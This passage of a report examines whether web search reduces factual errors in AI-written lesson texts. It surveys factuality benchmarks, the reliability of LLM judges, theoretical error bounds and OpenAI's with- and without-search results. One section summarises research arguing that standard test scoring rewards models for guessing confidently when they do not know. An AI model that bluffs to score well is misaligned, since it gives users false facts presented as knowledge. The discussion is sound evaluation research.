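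A fixed K also sets the same target number of facts for easy and difficult questions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues instead compare each answer with a list of relevant facts. When one model was asked why English was not the official language of the United States, its answer stated that the country had no official language but did not explain why. The answer had a precision of 100% and a recall of 34%. Recall depends heavily on the list, though. GPT-4o had a recall of 77% when some of the listed facts came from its own answers, and 17% when they came from answers by Reddit users.

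### What distorts the numbers

The largest distortion comes from claims that the checker can neither confirm nor refute. In a study by Song and colleagues, annotators compared 320 claims with search results and found that 55% were supported and 3% were contradicted. The remaining 42% were inconclusive, usually because the results did not mention part of the claim. VeriScore counts inconclusive claims as unsupported, so the error rate for these claims is 3% if only contradicted claims count as errors and 45% if all unsupported claims do.

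A checker's failed searches matter most for obscure facts, which few sources cover. For example, the parish website may be the only source for a true statement about a village quarry, and a checker that misses that site will mark the statement as unsupported. Some of the apparent rise in errors on rare subjects may come from these failed searches.

FActScore also marks a model down for claims that are irrelevant to the request, even when they are not errors. Perplexity, the search product in the test, scored 71.5%, and it lost more of its score to irrelevant claims than to unsupported ones because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. The score also depends on how the software splits the text into claims. If it also extracted "Lyme Regis is a place", "Anning had a father" and "Tray was a dog" from the example passage, precision would rise from 9/10 to 12/13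 without any change to the text.

A checker that searches the web may also rely on the same incorrect page as the writer. VeriScore uses each claim as its own search query, so the query about the plesiosaur would include "1832", which favours pages with the misprint. The judge receives only titles, links and short extracts from the results. It should mark the claim as unsupported if the results include both the misprint and a page with the right year, but the search might not return the right page.

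Checking claims against the web probably makes retrieval look more accurate than it is. An error copied from a web page has at least one page that seems to confirm it, while an error from parametric knowledge may have none. An automatic checker could therefore catch more errors in a draft written without search than in one written with it, even if both contained the same number. Checking against a fixed source such as Wikipedia avoids this problem unless the writer also copied from that source.

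### Benchmarks for writing from sources

Some benchmarks test only groundedness or citation support. ALCE (2023) was an early benchmark for text with citations. It checked whether the cited passages supported each statement, using a natural language inference model, which predicts whether one text follows from another.

The RAG track at TREC, a long-running series of evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also uses human assessors. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, describe the 2025 round. Research groups received 105 requests and wrote answers of up to 400 words from a fixed collection of web pages, with citations for each sentence. Assessors read the first page cited for a sentence and gave 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Two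 scores follow:

Weighted precision = points / number of citations assessed

Weighted recall = points / number of sentences

In the Anning passage, the first two sentences earn 1 point each. The third earns 0.5 because the guide does not describe the skeleton as the first complete one. The fourth has no citation and earns 0. Weighted precision divides the total by the three cited sentences (2.5/3, or 0.83), and weighted recall divides it by all four (2.5/4, or 0.63), so the gap between them reflects how much of the text has no citation.

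The 2025 results were poor. Among the 55 entries that NIST assessors graded for support, the median weighted recall was about 0.41. Supporting every sentence is easy when an answer leaves out nearly everything, and the entry with the highest weighted recall, 0.84, included only 6% of the points that assessors considered essential to a good answer. The entry that covered the most essential points, 39%, had a weighted recall of 0.36.

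Automatic checks inside a system don't guarantee good citations either. In *CFDA at TREC 2025 Retrieval-Augmented Generation Track (RAG)*, Wu, Ko and colleagues describe a system in which a language model keeps only the citations it judges to directly support a sentence. NIST assessors gave the group's entries a weighted precision of about 0.3.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's suite of four tests, all of which use LLM judges. The grounding test is the closest to lesson writing. A model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens and writes a long answer using only that document. Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, grade the whole answer, and a single ungrounded claim makes it fail. An answer also fails if it is too vague to be useful, such as a summary of wind power that mentions "some challenges" without naming any. In December 2025, Gemini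 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, GPT-5 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%. The suite's search test asks for short answers such as a name or a number, so its results are less informative about long text.

Different judges can produce considerably different scores. The first version of the grounding test used the same prompts with three older judges, and Gemini 2.0 Flash led it with 83.6%, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). That is higher than any of the newer models scored a year later. Models are unlikely to have become worse at this task, so the new judges are probably stricter.

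### How far LLM judges agree with people

Annotators don't always agree on these tasks, though they come close on narrow questions. In the FActScore study, pairs of annotators gave the same label to 88–96% of claims. In a study by Song and colleagues, all three annotators agreed on 82% of a sample of 50.

Agreement is lower for whole sentences with citations. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, compared GPT-4o with NIST assessors on 6,742 pairs of sentences and cited passages. GPT-4o and the assessors chose the same label, out of three, for 56% of the pairs. GPT-4o labelled 18% of the pairs as having no support, while the assessors gave that label to 35%, so the model was much more lenient. On a different set of requests, where assessors saw GPT-4o's label before deciding, agreement was 72%, perhaps partly because the label influenced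 them.

When GPT-4o and the original human assessors disagreed, the humans may have been wrong. Thakur and colleagues had another person reassess 537 pairs to study the disagreements. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The new assessor's kappa was 0.27 with GPT-4o and 0.07 with the original assessors. Both figures are low, which suggests that tired or hurried people also make many mistakes when they compare a sentence with a long passage.

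LLM judges are better at ranking systems than at grading individual sentences. In the 2025 track, the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B ranked the entries in roughly the same order as the human assessors did but scored every entry higher, raising the top one from 0.84 to 0.95. Such a judge is therefore useful for choosing between two systems but unreliable for telling a teacher how many sentences have good sources.

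The FACTS judges often misjudge individual answers too. Cheng and colleagues tested them on 320 answers that people had already graded. Their published figures imply that 68 of the answers were ungrounded, and that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 of those while GPT-5 caught 46. GPT-5 also wrongly failed 69 of the 252 grounded answers. Passing every answer would have been correct more often than either judge was, but would have caught none of the ungrounded answers.

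Missed errors and false alarms can cancel out in the overall score. Min and colleagues report that their automatic scores came within two percentage points of the human ones, but only when they chose the best judge for each system. Their results for ChatGPT, which wrote without search, and Perplexity, which wrote with it, show how much that choice matters. The table gives each system's FActScore as assessed by people and by three automatic judges that could all consult Wikipedia.

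| Judge | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Perplexity's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58.3% | 71.5% | 13.2 points |
| ChatGPT | 65.1% | 72.3% | 7.2 points |
| LLaMA with a second, word-prediction check | 58.7% | 61.6% | 2.9 points |
| LLaMA alone | 75.4% | 71.6% | −3.8 points |

LLaMA alone graded Perplexity almost exactly right but overrated ChatGPT by 17 points, which reversed the ranking. These judges date from 2023, and current ones should do better. Still, the table shows that a judge can be accurate on text written with search and badly wrong on text written without it, so comparing the two kinds of text requires people to check a sample of claims from each.

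## What theory says retrieval can and cannot fix

A model that writes from memory can get a rare fact wrong because its training text never contained the fact, or because training stored it too imprecisely to recover. Theorists have derived a minimum error rate for each case. Both results assume that the model must answer from memory, so they don't apply to a system that can look the fact up. The benefit of retrieval depends on how often it finds good evidence.

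### Facts that appear once in training

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) starts with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model that was never given a person's birthday can't work it out from their name, so it can only guess, and 364 of the 365 possible guesses are wrong.

The singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, estimates how often a model has to guess. The idea comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much is missing from a sample. If many birthdays appear exactly once, many others that are just as obscure probably don't appear at all. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are one-offs, about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, teaches the model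 to imitate its source, so it states birthdays for such people about as often as the source does. Nearly all of those dates are wrong.

With at least 99% probability, the error rate on such facts satisfies

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where *s* is the singleton rate, *w* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays) and *N* is the number of training examples. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration, the gap between the model's probabilities and real frequencies. Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after pretraining, because a miscalibrated model could improve its predictions simply by rescaling its probabilities. If *δ* is zero, a singleton rate of 20% gives a floor of about 19% with a billion examples but only about 8% with a million.

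The theorem also assumes that each fact has only one possible wording and that the training text contains no errors. Relaxing either assumption should raise the error rate. An older version of the theorem, by Kalai and Vempala, was less closely tied to truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the older version counted a statement as a fact if the source of the training documents could produce it. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate if it correctly described a village quarry that Wikipedia never mentions.

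Developers could teach a model to admit ignorance in the training that follows pretraining. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of how standard tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

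Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, the model loses three points for a wrong answer. A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2. Search doesn't remove the need for such a rule. If no page gives the year the quarry opened, ordinary scoring still rewards a model for inventing one.

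### Facts that training stores imprecisely

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider a model that has seen every fact but has limited memory for storing them. They assume that the facts are random and that plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber them. The model gives each statement a confidence score, and they ask which scores make the best use of the limited memory.

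One might expect the best strategy to be forgetting some facts or giving doubtful ones a middling score. Guo and Li prove that, under the usual training objective, it is to give every fact the same high score and to give that score to some falsehoods too. If *q* is the share of falsehoods that receive it, then

memory per fact, in bits = log₂(1/q)

With 5 bits per fact, *q* is 1/32. If we apply this roughly to birthdays, about 11 of the 364 wrong dates for each person would get the same confidence score from the model as the right one. With 10 bits, there would be about one such date for every three people. A stricter confidence threshold can't remove these errors without also removing the true facts, because both have the same score.

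Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, combine both causes of error in one formula. Suppose there are *N* possible questions with *K* equally likely answers each, and the model has seen the answers to *M* of them and has *B* bits to store them. Then

error rate ≥ (M/N) · D(B/M) + (1 − M/N) · (1 − 1/K)

where D(B/M) is the lowest possible error rate on facts stored with B/M bits each. The first term covers facts the model has seen, and the second covers those it has to guess. With ten possible answers, exact storage takes 3.32 bits per fact, so 160 bits can hold 48 facts. If the model spreads the 160 bits over 50 facts, it gets at least 1.1% of them wrong. If it spreads them over 500, it gets at least 65% wrong.

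The formula assumes that all facts share the memory equally. A model that could store facts selectively might keep 48 perfectly and none of the rest. Real training probably falls between the two and favours common facts, since errors on those add more to the training loss.

When Wang and colleagues taught real models invented facts through a small set of extra parameters, errors rose with the number of facts. The model they tested with several phrasings began to fail on reworded questions before direct ones. This resembles the failures to recall stored facts that Calderon and colleagues found in GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

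Both storage results concern facts that a model cannot infer from other facts. Much of a science lesson can be inferred from general principles. For example, a model that has learned how sediment buries and preserves bones can explain many fossils it has never read about. But the names, dates and local details that personalise the lesson are much closer to the random facts in the theorems.

### Does frequency still predict accuracy?

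In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were 10 such documents and over 55% when there were 10,000. The count was rough, since only about 60% of a sample of these documents contained relevant information.

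People who could read the background text were most accurate on the rare questions, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to selected questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the first training run, which suggests that the number of relevant documents itself affects accuracy.

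In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) tested models on 14,000 questions, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how often each subject is written about. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters answered 15% correctly and the much larger GPT-3 answered 19% correctly. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects.

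Frontier models now recall far more facts, but they still do worse on rare subjects. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, is worse at recalling facts from little-read Wikipedia pages than from widely read ones. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) collected long answers from three language models about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. More than three-quarters of these subjects came from the least-read tier of Wikipedia pages. Even frontier models made claims that Wikipedia did not support.

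Two other studies suggest that rarity reduces how much strong models know about a subject more than it reduces the accuracy of what they say. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4's recall was 24% for the least popular group of subjects and 39% for the most popular, while its precision was 76% and 79%. *LLMpedia* (2026) checked articles by GPT-5-mini. For subjects with no Wikipedia page but some usable web evidence, checks against that evidence found 0.6% of claims false and 41.8% unverifiable. For subjects with a Wikipedia page, checks against Wikipedia found 1.2% false and 30.5% unverifiable. The articles came from an encyclopedia the model wrote itself, so it may have kept to what it knew. It has less freedom to do that when a teacher asks for a passage about a particular village.

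Open models still have large gaps in their factual knowledge. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, tested five of them on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, with eight attempts per question in both Arabic and English. Depending on the model and language, 67–93% of the facts were unknown, meaning that fewer than a quarter of the attempts were right. Popularity made only a modest difference, and every model failed on more than half of the facts even in the most popular tenth. The models also tended to lack the same facts, so asking a second model is a poor substitute for looking something up.

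Even a famous subject can have long-tail facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that models' accuracy on names rose much more with a subject's prominence than their accuracy on dates did. One explanation is that a model learns a fact only if the training data mentions that particular fact often enough. A model may be reliable on the main facts about Mary Anning but unreliable on the year her dog died.

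### When retrieval pays

Retrieval helps if the errors it prevents outnumber the errors it introduces. Suppose that search finds adequate evidence for a share *h* of the claims in a text. Adequate evidence has to be correct as well as sufficient, so the page with the misprinted plesiosaur date doesn't count. If the error rate is e_good with such evidence and e_bad without it, the overall rate is

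error = h · e_good + (1 − h) · e_bad

If the same model has an error rate of e_none when it doesn't search, search lowers the rate only when

h > (e_bad − e_none) / (e_bad − e_good)

If the error rate were 8% without search, 1% with good evidence and 12% with bad evidence (invented figures), search would reduce errors only if *h*, the share of claims for which it finds good evidence, exceeded 4/11, or about 36%. If *h* were 90%, the error rate would be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 12% = 2.1%, about a quarter of the rate without search.

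The break-even point depends heavily on how often the model gets the facts right without retrieval. The table also uses invented rates, with bad evidence always adding four percentage points to the error rate.

| Facts | Error without search | With good evidence | With bad evidence | Break-even *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 2% | 1% | 6% | 80% |
| Less known | 8% | 1% | 12% | 36% |
| Rare | 30% | 1% | 34% | 12% |

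Even a mediocre search helps with rare facts. If it finds good evidence half the time, the error rate falls from 30% to 17.5%. For well-known facts, a search that finds good evidence 95% of the time lowers the error rate only from 2% to 1.25%. But *h*, the chance of finding good evidence, is likely to be lower for rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues found that a standard word-matching search of Wikipedia was somewhat less likely to retrieve the answer when the fact was rare in training text.

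GPT-3's results in the study by Mallen and colleagues allow a check on the formula. Each question came with the single best passage from a Wikipedia search. Retrieval corrected 17% of the answers and spoiled 10%. The passage contained the answer in 88% of the cases that retrieval corrected, but in only 14% of those it spoiled. Their published figures imply these error rates:

| | Passage contains the answer (42% of questions) | Passage lacks it (58%) |
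|---|---|---|
| Error without retrieval | 49% | 78% |
| Error with retrieval | 16% | 90% |

Overall, the error rate fell from 66% to 59%. The simple formula uses a single error rate for the model without search, but the top row shows that GPT-3 already answered more questions correctly when the search could find the answer. With a separate starting error rate for each column, retrieval breaks even when about a quarter of the passages contain the answer, compared with about a third under the simple formula. The measurements are out of date, but the same correction applies to any model that is weakest where search is weakest.

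Mallen and colleagues also tried retrieving only for less popular subjects and having GPT-3 write its own background passage for the others. This reached 46.5% accuracy, which was 5.3 points higher than the best method that treated all questions alike. A lesson writer could likewise search for the history of the quarry but not for the meaning of "fossil".

### From false claims to flawed texts

If a text contains *n* claims, each with probability *e* of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that the text has no errors is (1 − e)ⁿ. The table shows this chance for a passage with 60 claims.

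| Claim-level error rate | Average number of false claims | Texts free of error |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4.8 | 0.7% |
| 4% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2.1% | 1.3 | 28% |
| 1% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 0.18% | 0.1 | 90% |

In the invented example, retrieval lowered the share of false claims from 8% to 2.1%. The average passage then has about a quarter as many false claims, but 72% of 60-claim passages still contain at least one. For 90% of passages to be free of error, at most about one claim in 570 could be false. If the retrieved pages also lead the model to write 100 claims per passage instead of 60, the share of error-free passages falls from 28% to 12% at the same 2.1% rate.

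Errors are rarely independent, though. Dependence doesn't change the average number of false claims, but it changes how they are spread across passages. If half the passages are on familiar subjects with a 1% error rate and half are on obscure subjects with a 7% rate, the average is still 4%, or 2.4 false claims per passage. But about 28% of passages are now free of error, compared with 9% if errors were independent. Nearly all of those are on familiar subjects, and only about 1% of the passages on obscure subjects are free of error.

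If each text makes 60 claims and 4% of all claims are wrong, anywhere from 0% to 96% of texts could be free of errors, depending on how the errors cluster. If 1% of claims are wrong, the range is 40% to 99%. Researchers therefore can't tell from a claim-level error rate how many lessons are safe to hand out, and have to count flawed texts directly.

Retrieval probably makes errors cluster more, because one bad page can supply several claims. This can happen when several things share a name. Braslavski and colleagues note that English Wikipedia has articles on eight Colorado Rivers. If a search returns the wrong one, the river's length, source and towns may all be wrong. A teacher has a good chance of catching such a passage by checking a few claims or looking at the page they came from. Scattered errors are harder to find. If each claim in a text independently has a 4% chance of being false,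 checking ten claims finds an error only about a third of the time.

### Looking things up and leaving things out

The lower bound on errors from guessing doesn't constrain a system that can avoid guessing. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the database is correct, the program never hallucinates. The theorem allows this because the program doesn't imitate how often people answer each question, so its *δ* is large. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the paper, likewise notes that even a model with search can't reach 100% accuracy, because some questions have no available answer, but it can still abstain.

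When a model relies on memory alone, abstaining can lose correct answers, because the model has to recognise which facts it doesn't know. Guo and Li prove that a model with limited memory must reject more true statements to make fewer false ones. This loss may be small in practice. In a simulation by Aijaz and colleagues, a rule for deciding when to answer cut hallucinations by a factor of 56 and lowered accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points. But models don't reliably abstain unprompted. Llama 3.1 8B expressed uncertainty on 51.5% of the facts it didn't know when asked in Arabic, but on only 5% when asked in English.

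Guo and Li, and Wang and colleagues, both point out that retrieval relaxes the memory limit, since the facts no longer have to fit in the parameters. The software can also decide more simply when to abstain, by checking whether any retrieved page states the fact. A model writing a lesson has a further advantage over one answering quiz questions. If no page gives the year the quarry opened, the passage can leave it out and describe the fossils that workers found there, provided a page records them.

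The theorems give no lower bound on the errors that remain when a retrieved page is wrong or the model misreads it, so experiments are needed to find out how common those errors are.

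## Experiments comparing the same model with and without search

Experiments that run the same model with and without search give the most direct evidence of retrieval's effect. The result can depend heavily on the topic. In tests by OpenAI, search lowered the error rate of its o4-mini model by 86% on biographies but raised it by about a third on explanations of general concepts. Search seems to help most with facts that the model recalls poorly but that are well documented on the web.

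### Early experiments

For *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) built a system that retrieved Wikipedia passages and wrote paragraph-length answers. When they gave it random passages instead, its answers were about as good. The system was evidently relying on knowledge stored in its parameters, so better search could hardly have improved its answers.

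Three years later, commercial models did use their search results, but the gains were still small. In *WILDHALLUCINATIONS*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) tested 15 models on 7,919 people, places, products and other named things that users had mentioned in real chatbot conversations. About half had no Wikipedia page. Each model wrote a paragraph about each subject, and software checked the claims in all 118,785 texts against up to ten web pages per subject.

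Four of the models could search the web: Command R and Command R+ from Cohere, and Sonar-Small and Sonar-Large from Perplexity. Zhao and colleagues ran these four again with search off and compared the share of subjects for which each model wrote a paragraph with no unsupported claims. Three models did better with search and Sonar-Large did worse, so the overall gain was slight.

Length probably explains part of this. The table compares the Sonar models, which Perplexity built on the Llama 3 family, with Llama 3 models of the same size. The last column is the product of the two before it, so it is approximate.

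| Model | Search | Claims per text | Unsupported claims | Unsupported claims per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | no | 27.4 | 21.4% | 5.9 |
| Sonar-Small | yes | 44.9 | 16.5% | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | no | 30.3 | 13.0% | 3.9 |
| Sonar-Large | yes | 40.9 | 14.8% | 6.1 |

Sonar-Small had a lower share of unsupported claims than Llama 3 8B but more of them per text, because its texts were much longer. Perplexity may have changed the models in other ways, so search may not explain the whole difference. For lessons, a word limit would prevent much of the extra length.

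To find out why models with search still made errors in 2024, Zhao and colleagues examined 119 claims by the two Command R models that the checking software had marked as unsupported. The software was wrong about 28% of them. Of the remaining errors, about 60% arose in the writing, even though the search had found the right information. For example, one model wrote that the programming library LibGDX was created in 2009, but the retrieved page said that its developer began work on a different framework that year. Another 24% involved web pages that contradicted each other, and only 6% came from searches that returned irrelevant pages.

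Models did much worse on rarer subjects without search, and search made them more consistent. However, both Command R models were still less accurate on subjects without a Wikipedia page. Zhao and colleagues also left out subjects for which they found no usable web page, so the results provide little evidence about the most obscure subjects.

### GPT-5 with browsing on and off

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety report released with GPT-5 in August 2025, gives a much clearer comparison. OpenAI used three sets of requests for long answers. LongFact-Concepts covers broad ideas, LongFact-Objects covers specific things such as people and places, and the FActScore set asks for biographies.

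OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, had error rates of 1.1% to 3.7% without browsing and 0.7% to 1.0% with it. The table gives the share of false claims, first without browsing and then with it, for all five models that OpenAI tested both ways.

| Model | LongFact-Concepts | LongFact-Objects | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
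| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9% → 0.6% | 1.8% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% → 0.9% | 3.1% → 1.9% | 7.8% → 2.1% |
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |

Browsing cut every model's error rate on biographies by 73–86%. Biographies are close to the ideal case for retrieval. They are full of arbitrary facts, such as dates, birthplaces and job titles, and the models make many errors on them without search. The people in the FActScore set also have Wikipedia pages, so a search for a person's name is likely to find a page with most of the facts.

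The break-even formula in the previous section gives a rough estimate of how often the search must have found good evidence. If all claims are equally hard and a failed search leaves the model no more accurate than it would be without search, gpt-5-thinking would need good evidence for at least 73% of its claims (1 − 1.0/3.7) to lower its error rate from 3.7% to 1.0%. A search for the history of a village quarry is unlikely to find good evidence that often.

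Search has fewer errors to correct in explanations of concepts, which rely more on general knowledge. OpenAI found that without browsing, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had error rates of 0.9% and 1.1% on the two LongFact sets, slightly lower than those of gpt-5-thinking. The LongFact requests are too easy to reveal much about current models, with or without search.

The choice of model mattered more than search did. On every set, gpt-5-thinking without browsing had a lower error rate than its predecessor, o3, with browsing. A school that uses an old model with search could therefore get less accurate lessons than one that uses a newer model without it, at least on well-documented subjects.

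If a passage has 60 claims and errors are independent, browsing would raise the chance that gpt-5-thinking makes no errors from 10% to 55% at the biography error rates, and from 51% to 66% at the LongFact-Concepts error rates. The fossil lesson falls between these two cases because it explains how fossils form but also tells the story of Mary Anning.

These calculations assume that browsing doesn't change the number of claims, and OpenAI doesn't report that number for this test. If browsing led the model to make 1.6 times as many claims about a concept, the number of false claims would stay about the same. For a biography, the model would have to make 3.7 times as many claims, which seems unlikely.

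### How OpenAI graded the answers

OpenAI used another language model, o3, to check the claims. One copy of o3 listed all the factual claims in an answer that were relevant to the request. A second copy received the claims in batches of ten, checked them with its browsing tool, and marked each one true, false or unsure. OpenAI's description of the test doesn't explain how unsure claims count. They probably don't count as errors, because the error rates are around 1% and checkers often fail to find evidence for true claims.

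OpenAI describes no check of the o3 grader against human judgements. The 75% agreement with people mentioned in the same part of its report is for a different grader, which OpenAI used on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. When OpenAI's researchers inspected the disagreements, they found that that grader tended to identify more errors correctly than the people did.

Fan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about graders of this type. They compared several automatic judges with the labels on which their two postgraduate annotators had agreed. An OpenAI model with web search matched the human label on whether the source supported the claim in 84.9% of cases, while the two annotators agreed with each other in 92.5%. Fan and colleagues' task was harder than checking a biography, so o3 may have done better in OpenAI's test.

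At such low error rates, even rare false alarms distort the result. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.5% of true claims, false alarms would account for most of gpt-5-thinking's 0.7% error rate on LongFact-Concepts with browsing.

The grader may also miss more errors in text written with search, because it can find the same faulty page that misled the writer. For this bias to explain the whole gain on biographies, a grader that never marked correct claims as wrong would have to catch errors 3.7 times as often in text written without search (for example, 90% of errors without search and 24% with it), which is hard to believe. For gpt-5-thinking on LongFact-Concepts, a ratio of 1.6 would be enough, such as 90% and 57%. The large gain on biographies is therefore probably real, but this bias could explain some or all of the small gain on concepts.

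### Real conversations and later models

On prompts that resembled real ChatGPT use, OpenAI tested GPT-5 only with browsing enabled. It found errors in 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims and 12.7% of o3's. At least one major error appeared in 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses and 22.0% of o3's. The claim-level error rate for gpt-5-thinking was several times its rate on the three benchmark sets. The claim-level figures include minor errors and come from a different grader, which may explain some of this gap, but real requests are probably also harder than LongFact.

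The responses were short, with an average of 7.2 correct claims for gpt-5-thinking. A 60-claim lesson contains about as many claims as eight of these responses. If major errors occurred independently and at the same rate per claim in lessons, about a third of lessons would contain at least one.

OpenAI published similar measurements for GPT-5.2 four months later. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that when the model could browse, fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong in each of five areas, including law and current events. Aigazine reports that across the same tests, 0.8% of claims were wrong and 5.8% of responses had at least one major error.

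OpenAI may have repeated the comparison with and without search for this model. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) cites a Mashable article that gives an average hallucination rate of 10.9%, falling to 5.8% with browsing. Aigazine reports 5.8% as the share of responses with a major error, so 10.9% is presumably the same measure without browsing. If so, search nearly halved that share. Both figures are second-hand, so this is weaker evidence than the GPT-5 comparison.

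Error rates from different OpenAI reports are hard to compare. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims on realistic prompts were wrong and that 4.8% of its responses contained major errors. By December, according to Aigazine, the first figure had fallen to 1.1% and the second had risen to 7.3% for the same model. OpenAI must have changed the prompts, the grader or the model between the two reports.

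For its next everyday model, OpenAI published only relative improvements. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) gives reductions in hallucination compared with earlier models, on two sets of difficult prompts:

| Prompts | Reduction with web search | Reduction without |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, law, finance and similar topics | 26.8% | 19.7% |
| Conversations that users flagged for errors | 22.5% | 9.6% |

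Without the absolute rates, nobody can calculate how much search itself reduces errors, but the figures suggest that it helps the new model more than it helped the earlier ones. For example, if search halved an earlier model's error rate on the flagged conversations, it would reduce the new model's to about 43% of its rate without search (0.5 × 0.775/0.904).

More recent OpenAI reports mainly compare one model with another. For the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a grader with web access checked answers to three sets of hard prompts. Peters's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* reports that the new model made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts and 37.3% fewer on flagged conversations. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests factuality only on flagged conversations, where Astra made substantially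 fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the error the user had reported.

None of these later reports repeats the comparison on LongFact and biographies. Newer models make fewer errors, which leaves less for search to correct, but they may also search better and interpret the results more accurately. The GPT-5 results therefore don't show how much search helps the models in use at the end of 2026.

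### HalluHard and citations that don't support the text

Models with search still make far more errors when every claim needs a supporting source. HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues from February 2026, requires such sources in law, research and medicine. After each opening question, a language model playing the user asks two follow-up questions. The judge looks up the cited sources and reads the full text of PDFs when necessary.

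The table gives hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues ran with and without search. In programming, the rate is the share of answers that use a nonexistent package, function or installation command. In the other fields, it is the share of claims that fail the citation check.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
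| GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

Averaged over the four fields, search halved the hallucination rate for Opus 4.5, to about 30%, but lowered it only from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Results were slightly worse with search for GPT-5.2 Thinking on law and Opus 4.5 on programming, but these differences may be due to chance. Without search, changing GPT-5.2's reasoning setting from low to medium raised its rate on law from 28.8% to 33.5%, a bigger change than search made.

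Fan and colleagues also separated two kinds of failure in answers to the research questions. Sometimes the cited work didn't exist or the model gave the wrong details for it, and sometimes the reference was correct but the work didn't support the claim. For example, one model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but wrote that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, the answers must not change over time.

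The published rates imply this breakdown of the claims:

| Model | Wrong or invented reference | Correct reference, unsupported claim | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models. For Opus 4.5, it also halved the share of claims that had a correct reference but weren't supported by it, while for GPT-5.2 Thinking that share hardly changed. A teacher who checks only that the links in a lesson lead to real pages would miss nearly all of the remaining failures.

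Part of the difference between the models may come from the sources they choose. The models couldn't open PDFs from the search results, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, so it may have described many of them from an abstract, a search extract or memory. Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, which are usually web pages that a model can read in full. This is mildly encouraging for school lessons, which can rely more on museum pages and encyclopedias than on research papers.

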